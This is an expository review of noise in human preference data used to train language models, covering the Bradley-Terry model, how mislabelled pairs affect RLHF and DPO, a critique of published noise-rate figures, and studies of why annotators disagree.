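# Noise in human preference data, and paying annotators for better labels

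## How preference data are collected and used

Preference data record which of two answers from a language model a person judged to be better. Developers use them late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. The people who judge the answers, called annotators, are usually paid contractors or crowdworkers. They sometimes guess or make mistakes, and they often disagree with one another. Researchers call the resulting bad labels noise. There is a small literature, on the border of machine learning and economics, on how to check and pay annotators to reduce it.

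Developers ask annotators to compare responses because judging is easier than writing. Someone who couldn't write a good explanation of a tax rule can often tell which of two explanations is clearer. Comparisons also work for tasks with no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter, where a program can't check whether the tone is right.

Models now do a good part of this judging themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, still describe human feedback as central to this stage of training, alongside synthetic data, which models generate. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is not known how the leading companies divide the work between people and models. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents.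 In their experiments, human data never won at equal cost. With $13,000 to spend, human data did beat the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of three models, but it never caught up on summarization. Because human labels cost so much more, careless ones waste more money.

### One pair, from prompt to label

Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* gives an example with no right answer. A prompt asks two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A is in neat rhyming couplets, while Poem B is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. An annotator picks one. The prompt, the two poems and the pick form a preference pair. By convention, the winner is called "chosen" and the loser "rejected". "Chosen" means only better than the alternative, so an answer to a factual question can be chosen even when both answers are wrong.

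Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, marked how strong the preference was, and continued the conversation. The team dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and trained on the rest as binary labels of equal weight, regardless of preference strength.

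OpenAI used a different format for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so annotators produce more comparisons for each answer they read, but one lapse of attention can spoil several pairs.

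These early projects already paid annotators in different ways. Bai and colleagues recruited on both Upwork, where hourly pay is simple to arrange, and Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80 percent of the data. The team selected workers by how well they wrote and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. Today specialist vendors handle much of this work. Lambert writes that a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and that the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the data from the early batches than from later ones.

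### From comparisons to scores

Training needs numbers, and a pile of picks has to become a score for each answer. Nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

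$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand expression is the logistic function, often written σ. If poem A scores 2 and poem B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the chance that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

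So under this model, annotators will disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. With a score difference of 1, about 27 in 100 careful annotators will pick the lower-scored poem. The formula doesn't explain why. Individual annotators may waver, or they may hold firm views that differ from person to person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat the probability of a choice as the share of the population that would make it, and each label as one random draw from that population's opinions.

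### What training does with a label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the labels in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. They adjust it to make the recorded choices more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula by minimising −log σ(r<sub>chosen</sub> − r<sub>rejected</sub>), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. In the second step, the language model generates new answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. No annotator checks the new answers, so what the reward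 model learned from the labels, including any errors, affects all their scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language model's own probabilities can supply the score. An answer scores high if the model in training gives it a higher probability than a frozen copy of the starting model does. The same Bradley-Terry loss can then be applied directly to the language model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

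Suppose A is clearly the better answer but the annotator clicks on B by mistake. Nothing in the data shows that the label is flipped, so training pushes the model towards the worse answer. DPO makes the model more likely to write B and less likely to write A. RLHF first raises the reward model's score for answers like B, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

A flipped label also pushes the model harder than a correct one once the model has begun to learn. In both methods, the size of an update grows with the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite of the labelled choice. If the model already correctly favours A by a score difference of 1, a correct label has a weight of 0.27 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.73, nearly three times as much. In DPO, every pair starts at a weight of one half because the model begins as an exact copy of its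 reference, and the imbalance appears as the model learns the correct order.

A model can still learn which answer is better when some labels are wrong, as long as most are correct. If annotators flip 20 percent of the labels at random across many similar pairs, the best-fitting probability for the better answer is 80 percent, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4, however large the true difference is. The model ranks the answers correctly but with too little confidence. This averaging fails when annotators err in the same direction. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Collecting more labels of that sort would strengthen the model's preference for links.

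To see whether training helped, researchers usually report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beats a comparison model's. A win rate of 50 percent means the two models did equally well. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, 85 percent of the time. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was compared with and who or what judged the answers. The judge may be a person, another language model or a reward model. The comparison is sometimes with a fixed set of reference answers, as in the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues.

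### Noise and agreement

The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from a reference taken as correct. It depends on the reference, which may be an expert's label, the developers' own view, or a majority vote. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) define noise as disagreement with the ground truth and give experts' preferences as an example of ground truth. In their experiments, they instead treat a reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth.

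The agreement rate is how often two judges give the same label to the same pair, so measuring it requires no reference labels. Two people choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 73 percent agreement among the annotators who labelled their training data. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found about 63 percent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, and called it poor. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks and agreed on 80 percent for helpfulness and 60 percent for summaries, though with so few pairs, sampling error could move either figure by ten points. Many projects report no agreement rate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers had no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

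Subtracting an agreement rate from 100 gives the disagreement rate, which is different from the noise rate. When two annotators disagree about a pair that has a right answer, one of them is right, so if both err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 27 percent implies that each errs about 16 percent of the time. If the pair has no right answer, disagreement doesn't imply that either annotator made an error.

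The InstructGPT reward models predicted about 72 percent of the choices made by the annotators whose labels had trained them, and about 70 percent of those made by other annotators. The misses reflect both the reward models' own shortcomings and the annotators' inconsistency, so they do not show that 28 or 30 percent of the labels were wrong.

### Why a label may differ from the reference

Suppose the reference favours poem A and an annotator has picked B. There are at least four possible reasons.

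An annotator may choose between two poems without having read them. Liu and colleagues model this carelessness by assuming that the annotator judges some pairs properly and guesses at random on the rest. They don't assume bad intent, since an annotator may guess just because they are tired. A guess matches the reference label half the time, so an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and matches the reference on all the others has a noise rate of only 10 percent.

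An annotator makes an honest error by trying and getting it wrong, perhaps for lack of expertise. The line between honest error and carelessness is not always clear. Anthropic's crowdworkers could have tested the dead links in seconds, but the company did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and someone who follows the instructions is hardly careless.

Or the two poems may be about equally good. The annotator still has to pick one, particularly if the form has no option for a tie, and might pick the other tomorrow. Liu and colleagues find that in three of the four preference datasets they examined, most pairs lack a clear winner. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect this to decades of survey research. People in surveys sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind,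 and annotators can do either even when they are paying full attention.

Finally, annotators may disagree because their tastes really do differ. One likes rhyme and another finds it childish, and each would say the same next month. Ghafouri and colleagues caution that some apparent differences of taste come from reading the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement, but they won't if the two understand the question the same way and value different things.

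Whether a label that reflects taste counts as an error depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule labels they dislike. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public, with some authority to decide how the system behaves. Testing annotators against the designers' answers suits the first role. Coyne considers a high agreement rate a sensible goal when annotators are tracking the designers' views or a matter of fact, but not when they are meant to show how opinion in a population is divided.

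Of these four reasons, only carelessness is plainly a matter of incentives. A careless annotator could have given a better label by trying, and money can make trying worthwhile. A bonus might also reduce honest errors by encouraging another minute of checking, but it will not supply knowledge that the annotator lacks. Extra effort helps little when two responses are nearly tied. Where annotators differ in taste, a bonus for matching the reference may even do harm, because it rewards them for guessing what the checker likes and hiding what they think. That is acceptable if their job is to extend the designers' judgement, but it spoils the data if their job is to represent anyone else. Researchers cannot tell from a single label which of the four reasons produced it.

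This raises three questions. The first is how much noise preference data contain. Liu and colleagues report that the rate can exceed 20 percent in many datasets. The second is how much that noise harms the trained model. The third is whether pay can reduce it, through either a simple bonus or a contract tied to measured quality.

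## Where the figure of more than 20 percent comes from

Liu and colleagues claim in one sentence of their literature review that noise exceeds 20 percent in many preference datasets, and their revision of April 2026 keeps that sentence. They cite four papers from 2023 for the claim and did not measure the rate themselves. Gao and colleagues had cited the same four papers in 2024 for the noise rates of reward models. Those papers report how well reward models predict human choices, not how often the humans were wrong.

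Gao and colleagues go further and state that 20 to 40 percent of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. Their evidence is ten rows of figures from earlier work, which the table below lists with the quantity each figure was calculated from. Nearly every figure is 100 minus an agreement rate or an accuracy.

| Who supplied the preferences | Data | Noise rate (%) | What lies behind the figure |
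|---|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 19–37 | Agreement between two people, without and with ties |
| AI judge | MT-Bench | 15–34 | Agreement between GPT-4 and a person, without and with ties |
| AI judge | Chatbot Arena (users' own questions) | 22–36 | Agreement between GPT-4 and a user, with ties, gives the 36; the 22 is unclear |
| AI judge | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22 | PaLM 2's match with confident human labels |
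| AI judge | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 27.9–30.9 | PaLM 2's match with human labels |
| AI judge | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 41.4–41.9 | GPT-4's match with human labels |
| Reward model | TL;DR | 21.3–27 | Two models' accuracy on human labels |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 26.3 | One model's accuracy on community votes |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8 | Accuracy of Meta's own two models |
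| Reward model | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 34.8 | Accuracy of a model with no training on these labels |

In nine of the ten rows, a model supplied the preferences and human labels were the reference. This is a sensible way to describe a model's preferences, since developers do train on labels from models, but we learn little about annotators from it because it treats their labels as correct. Liu and colleagues cite the reward-model papers in a study of how to monitor and pay human annotators, so readers will naturally assume that the noise is human. They also write that preference data usually have no true label because annotators may legitimately differ, which leaves no obvious reference for a noise rate.

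The figures still carry some information about people, but to extract it one needs to know how often the model was wrong.

### What the reward-model figures measured

To measure a reward model's accuracy, researchers hold back some labelled pairs during training, have the model score both answers in each pair, and count how often the annotator's choice gets the higher score. As with the InstructGPT reward models, the annotator isn't necessarily wrong when the other answer scores higher.

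The TL;DR row is based on 64,000 human choices between summaries. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained two models on them. The first compared both summaries directly and matched the annotators on 73.23 percent of the held-back pairs. The remaining 27 percent is the figure in the table. The second scored each summary separately and matched them on 71.34 percent, which would have given 29 percent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also trained a model that compares two answers directly, without the Bradley-Terry assumption. It reached about 78 percent on TL;DR, close to what the 21.3 in that row implies. The "noise rate" on this one summarization task therefore ranges from about 22 to 29 percent, depending on the model.

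The SHP row is a more extreme case. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, UltraRM, that correctly predicted 73.7 percent of the SHP choices, and the row's 26.3 percent is the remainder. Other reward models in their comparison have accuracies on SHP from 51.6 to 80.0 percent, so the same subtraction would give this one dataset a noise rate anywhere from 20 to about 48 percent, depending on the model. SHP is also an odd dataset to cite in an argument about paying annotators, because its labels are unpaid community votes.

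The 34.8 percent figure for WebGPT measures human error even less directly. Cui and colleagues did not train UltraRM on WebGPT; they used the data to test how well the model generalized. UltraRM got 65.2 percent right. Some of the misses must come from the data being unfamiliar, but the result doesn't show how many.

The remaining row is for Llama 2, Meta's family of chat models. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. On held-back comparisons from its own domain, the safety model predicted 64.5 percent of the choices and the helpfulness model 63.2 percent. The table lists the percentages they got wrong, 35.5 and 36.8. Accuracy was still rising as Meta added data and enlarged the models, so at least some of the errors were due to the models.

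### What the figures for AI judges measured

The judges in the next group were mostly general-purpose language models that researchers simply asked which answer was better. Gao and colleagues label this group "Constitutional AI", although that term refers to a method in which a model judges answers by written principles.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 label pairs and counted how often it agreed with the human annotator. With the best prompts, the largest version matched 78.0 percent of the labels for summaries, 69.1 percent for helpfulness and 72.1 percent for harmlessness. For summaries they used only pairs on which the annotator had been highly confident, so the 22 percent disagreement in the table leaves out the harder pairs. The medium-sized version matched 73.8 percent of the same summary labels and the smallest 62.7 percent. The smallest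 version's extra 15 points of disagreement came from using a smaller model, since the human labels were the same.

On Meta's data, GPT-4 matched only 58.6 percent of the helpfulness labels and 58.1 percent of the safety labels. Meta's annotators had worked from detailed guidelines, while GPT-4 received only a request to choose the better answer. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in instructions rather than from mistakes by either.

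Some of an AI judge's apparent noise also comes from the human annotators it is compared with. In a check on 400 pairs, Cui and colleagues found that the same GPT-4 judgements agreed with individual annotators 59.7 percent of the time, with ties counted, and with the majority of three annotators 68.6 percent of the time. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models. In a random sample, GPT-4's preferences agreed with those of student annotators on 75.4 percent of helpfulness pairs and 78.0 percent of harmlessness pairs. On a separate set of pairs where all three annotators agreed, the figures were 84.7 and 97.6 percent. Unanimous pairs are also easier to judge, so the more reliable reference explains only part of the rise.

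### The one row about people

The only figure for humans, 19 to 37 percent, comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who tested whether a strong language model could stand in for human evaluators in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. For this test they built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered all of them, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes.

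These voters were mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues counted them as experts, more skilled than the average crowd worker. Zheng and colleagues measured how often two people who judged the same question agreed, and never compared the votes with a correct answer. Gao and colleagues therefore inaccurately describe the voters as crowd workers and their preferences as 19 to 37 percent noisy.

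The disagreement rate is 19 or 37 percent depending only on how ties are treated. With tie votes left out, two people agreed 81 percent of the time on the first question of each conversation, compared with 50 percent for random voting. With ties counted as a third possible answer, they agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random voting. On the follow-up questions, agreement was 82 percent without ties and 67 percent with them. Both disagreement rates come from largely the same votes, so the higher one doesn't indicate worse labels. It is higher because it counts two people as disagreeing when one says "slightly better" and the other says "about equal."

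The two ends of the AI row for MT-Bench also differ because of how ties are treated. GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time with ties excluded and 66 percent with ties included. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask their own questions and vote between two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with voters 64 percent of the time with ties included, which gives the disagreement figure of 36. The 22 has no obvious source. With ties excluded, the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested agreed with voters 83 to 87 percent of the time, which would give 13 to 17.

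Even the 81 percent figure is hard to apply to training data. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to a base model with no training as an assistant, so many comparisons were between chatbots of very different quality. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 percent for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal pairs. Developers who compare two answers from the same model, or from two versions of it, will have fewer easy pairs.

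When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's judgement. Voters called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. Perhaps a third of the disagreements were slips or weakly held preferences, although some voters may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Converting disagreement into error

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate does imply an error rate. Let every pair have one right answer, and let two annotators each get it wrong with probability $e$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

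$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

This rearranges to $2a - 1 = (1-2e)^2$, and for annotators who do better than chance

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 81 percent then means that each annotator errs about 11 percent of the time, a little over half the 19 percent in the table. Agreement of 63 percent means about 25 percent error. However, the formula allows only two answers, so it does not fit MT-Bench's 63 percent. If voters can also choose a tie, and errors split evenly between the two wrong options, agreement is $(1-e)^2 + e^2/2$ and the error rate is 22 percent.

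We can try the two-answer formula on the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If both groups erred equally often, each was wrong on about 25 percent of the pairs. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong on 37 percent. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which scenario is closer to the truth.

For a reward model the two error rates will generally differ. Let the annotator err with probability $e$ and the model with probability $m$, again independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is $d = e(1-m) + m(1-e)$, and

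$$e = \frac{d-m}{1-2m}$$

UltraRM disagreed with 26.3 percent of the SHP labels. That is the labels' error rate only if UltraRM never makes a mistake. If the model was wrong 10 percent of the time, about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. If it was wrong 20 percent of the time, between 10 and 11 percent of the labels were wrong. If the model's mistakes account for all the disagreement, none of the labels were wrong.

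There is enough information to use both formulas for the TL;DR summaries. Lee and colleagues quote an estimate from the OpenAI team that collected the labels that annotators agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time. That implies an error rate of 13 to 16 percent for each annotator. The better of the two models in *SLiC-HF* disagreed with 26.8 percent of the labels, which implies that the model's error rate was 16 to 18 percent. On these assumptions, the model's mistakes contribute slightly more than the annotators' to the 27 in the table.

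MT-Bench gives a similar result. If people erred 11 percent of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them on 85 percent of the pairs without ties, GPT-4 erred on about 6 percent, well below the 15 percent in its row.

### Clear pairs and near-ties

These conversions also assume that every pair is equally hard to judge, which is untrue. The best evidence is from Meta, whose annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. The table shows how often each Llama 2 reward model predicted their choices in its own domain.

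| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Safety: accuracy (%) | Helpfulness: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 63.2 |

When annotators saw a clear difference in safety, the model disagreed with only 5.7 percent of their choices. If the model's errors were independent of the annotators', the annotators were wrong at most that often, because the model's own mistakes can only add to the disagreement. On near-ties, the model did little better than chance. Meta notes that annotators also agreed with one another more often when the two answers were clearly different. A single noise rate of 35.5 percent for the safety data therefore averages over pairs whose labels are almost all predictable and near-ties whose labels are hardly predictable.

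Because some pairs are harder than others, the first formula underestimates the error rate. Suppose half the pairs are so clear that nobody errs, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Two annotators will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the close ones, or 75 percent overall. For that level of agreement, the formula gives an error rate of 15 percent, but the true rate is 25 percent, because each annotator gets half of the close pairs wrong.

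If annotators err independently on each pair and do no worse than chance on any of them, 25 percent is the highest possible error rate for that level of agreement. The average error rate then lies between the formula's value and 100 minus the agreement rate. For the 81 percent agreement on MT-Bench, that is between 11 and 19 percent. The 19 in the table would be correct if all the disagreement came from pairs that voters could not tell apart. A wrong label matters least on those pairs, since the two answers are nearly equally good.

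### Errors that annotators share

A more serious problem is that annotators often make the same mistake. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a fluent but false answer that every annotator mistakenly prefers, and annotators err independently on 12 percent of the rest. Two annotators will agree on 81 percent of the pairs, yet 21 percent of the labels will be wrong. Adding annotators and taking a majority vote would not correct the shared mistakes, because every annotator makes them.

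Reward models are especially prone to this because they learn from the labels. For instance, a model trained on the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers is likely to learn their preference for responses with dead links and then agree with the mistaken labels. This raises its measured accuracy, and the disagreement rate doesn't include those errors.

So the true error rate will be lower than the figure in the table of noise rates if the model made many of the mistakes, and it may be higher if annotators and the model share a bias. The formulas do not apply when two people disagree because they want different things from an answer.

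### Agreement rates in other preference data

Agreement rates between people are at least unaffected by a reward model's mistakes. The table below lists published rates and the people compared. The last column gives the error rate each figure would imply if the judges erred independently and equally often, on pairs of equal difficulty. For the two rates that count ties, the calculation uses the version of the formula with three possible answers.

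| Reported by | Data | Judges compared | Agreement (%) | Implied error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, quoting OpenAI | TL;DR summaries | Annotators with one another | 73–77 | 13–16 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT training data | Annotators with one another | 73 | 16 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic dialogues | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63 | 25 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | MT-Bench, first question, no ties | Mostly graduate students | 81 | 11 |
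| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | MT-Bench, first question, ties counted | Mostly graduate students | 63 | 22 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | Pairs from UltraFeedback and three test sets, ties counted | Three students | 55–58 | 26–29 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | RMB, helpfulness | Students | 70 | 18 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | RMB, harmlessness | Students | 86 | 8 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Helpfulness, 50 pairs | Two of the authors | 80 | 11 |
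| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Summaries, 50 pairs | Two of the authors | 60 | 28 |

Nobody checked the labels in any of these rows against an answer key. The implied error rates run from 8 to 29 percent, and about half are below 20. Where no ties were counted, the rates are minimums unless the independence assumption fails in some unusual way, because uneven difficulty and shared mistakes both push the true rate up. An error rate above 20 percent is therefore quite possible for several of these datasets, at least on tasks where a label can be wrong, but the evidence does not show that human annotators in general have error rates that high.

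These agreement rates also shouldn't be used to rank the annotators, because the benchmarks differed in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues made theirs hard on purpose by leaving out pairs in which one answer was far better than the other, and their annotators had to choose a winner every time. But the annotators also had written lists of the features a good answer to each prompt should have, which may have increased agreement. MT-Bench was easier because it included lopsided matches. Agreement of 70 percent on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark may therefore reflect work as careful as 81 percent on MT-Bench.

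Zhou and colleagues also checked how agreement varied with difficulty. They had two language models judge each pair ten times and used the consistency of the verdicts as a measure of confidence. The human annotators agreed with one another 66 percent of the time on the pairs with the lowest confidence and 79 percent of the time on those with the highest, so the pairs that were difficult for the models tended to be difficult for people too.

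## What the disagreement consists of

An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. To find out, researchers have read the disputed pairs or compared one person's repeated judgments of the same thing. They find that clear mistakes affect perhaps one pair in twenty. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from taste, unclear requests and people who don't hold a firm opinion.

### Mistakes that other people can spot

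Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, audited the helpful and harmless dialogues that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They scored both answers in every pair with eight reward models and counted how many models gave the annotator's choice the higher score. All eight did on 37 percent of the pairs, four to seven did on another 37 percent, one to three did on 18.7 percent, and none did on 7.1 percent. The last two groups make up the paper's headline figure, that more than 25 percent of the data are doubtful.

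That figure has the same weakness as the noise rates in the previous section, since the reward models may be the ones that are wrong. But Yeh and colleagues also read some of the pairs. They drew 40 from each of the four groups and asked three people to relabel them and explain their choices. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad.

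Yeh and colleagues used the explanations to identify six sources of unreliable labels. One is plain mislabelling. Another is questions whose right answer depends on the tastes of the person asking, such as requests for travel tips. Annotators may also apply different criteria, for example when one answer is direct and the other asks a useful follow-up question. They may also set different thresholds for how good an answer must be. The last two sources are pairs in which both answers give harmful advice and pairs in which both are false or irrelevant.

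Mislabelling was common only where all eight reward models disagreed with the label. In one such pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred the advice to ask the dog over a list of beds and toys. Of the pairs in this group where the new annotators also disagreed with the original label, 64 percent were plain mistakes. If that share held for the whole group, such mistakes would make up about 4.6 percent of the dataset. The true figure is probably higher, because Yeh and colleagues did not count mistakes among pairs where a few reward models agreed with the label. The estimate also rests on no more than 40 pairs.

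Mislabelling explained only 2 percent of the cases where the three new annotators disagreed with each other, while differences in taste, criteria and thresholds explained 94 percent.

More careful annotators might therefore have corrected about 5 percent of these labels, not 25 percent. Better pay would not improve the labels on pairs in which both answers are bad. Such pairs were especially common in the harmlessness data, where 39 percent of the labels were doubtful, compared with 21 percent for helpfulness. A "both are bad" button would solve this problem at almost no cost.

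Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data according to the source of the problem. They flipped the 7 percent of labels that no reward model agreed with. They also removed the harmlessness pairs whose labels one to three models agreed with, about 8 percent of all pairs, because many of these had two bad answers. They kept everything else, including pairs where the choice was a matter of taste. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of the time.

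This result is encouraging, but it counts ties as successes. The reward models also selected which labels to flip, so the trained model may have improved partly by learning the reward models' preferences, which GPT-4o may share.

### Length, format and unclear requests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers on a scale of 1 to 5 in each of about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in only 11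 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the team drew up a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset that had split the annotators. Three team members then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well with one another. The shares below add up to more than 100 percent because disagreement over one pair can have several causes.

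| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
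| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error accounts for less than 25 percent of the disagreements. Both readings go further than the evidence. The last row counts pairs in which an *answer* contained an error, which one annotator may have missed or thought unimportant. The list has no category for annotators who guessed. Suppose three people prefer the shorter of two answers and a fourth clicks on the longer one without reading either. Anyone reviewing the pair later will probably attribute the disagreement to length.

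The last row still gives a rough count of the cases where closer reading could have helped. These make up between 5 and 6 percent of all pairs in each dataset, close to the estimate from Anthropic's data, although the two studies define a mistake differently. Bonuses might reduce these cases, along with an unknown number of guesses in the other rows. Bonuses would not help with unclear requests, which developers can rewrite or drop.

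A reward model could limit the harm from divided pairs by giving their two answers nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by measuring the probability that a random divided pair has a smaller score difference than a random agreed one. Chance would give 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label, so their score differences were about as large when people were split as when they agreed.

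Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better. One that predicts a mean and a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred answer as accurately as the standard models. The best result, 0.65 on HelpSteer2, came from a model that predicts how annotators' scores are spread from 1 to 5. That is better than chance but too low to rely on for finding divided pairs.

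### People who disagree with themselves

Real differences of taste should last, so another approach is to ask the same person twice. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. They did so 59 percent of the time when they had first called an answer only slightly better, and 74 percent of the time otherwise.

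These people agreed with themselves about as often as different annotators agree with one another in many preference datasets. If every pair were equally hard, 68 percent self-agreement would mean that each person departed from their usual choice about 20 percent of the time. With so few comparisons, that figure could easily be off by ten points, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators does not come from lasting differences in values.

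Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a real preference. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20 percent. A second count in the same paper, covering about 44,000 similar pairs, gives 55 percent, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

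One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to exactly the same exchange. They classed 25 as answers from people with no opinion, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as misreading or confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view.

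These classes depend on whether the researchers thought someone could plausibly hold a stable opinion about the content, so someone who rated a greeting carelessly would be put in the "no opinion" class. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, though a person can pass an attention check and still score a greeting without thinking.

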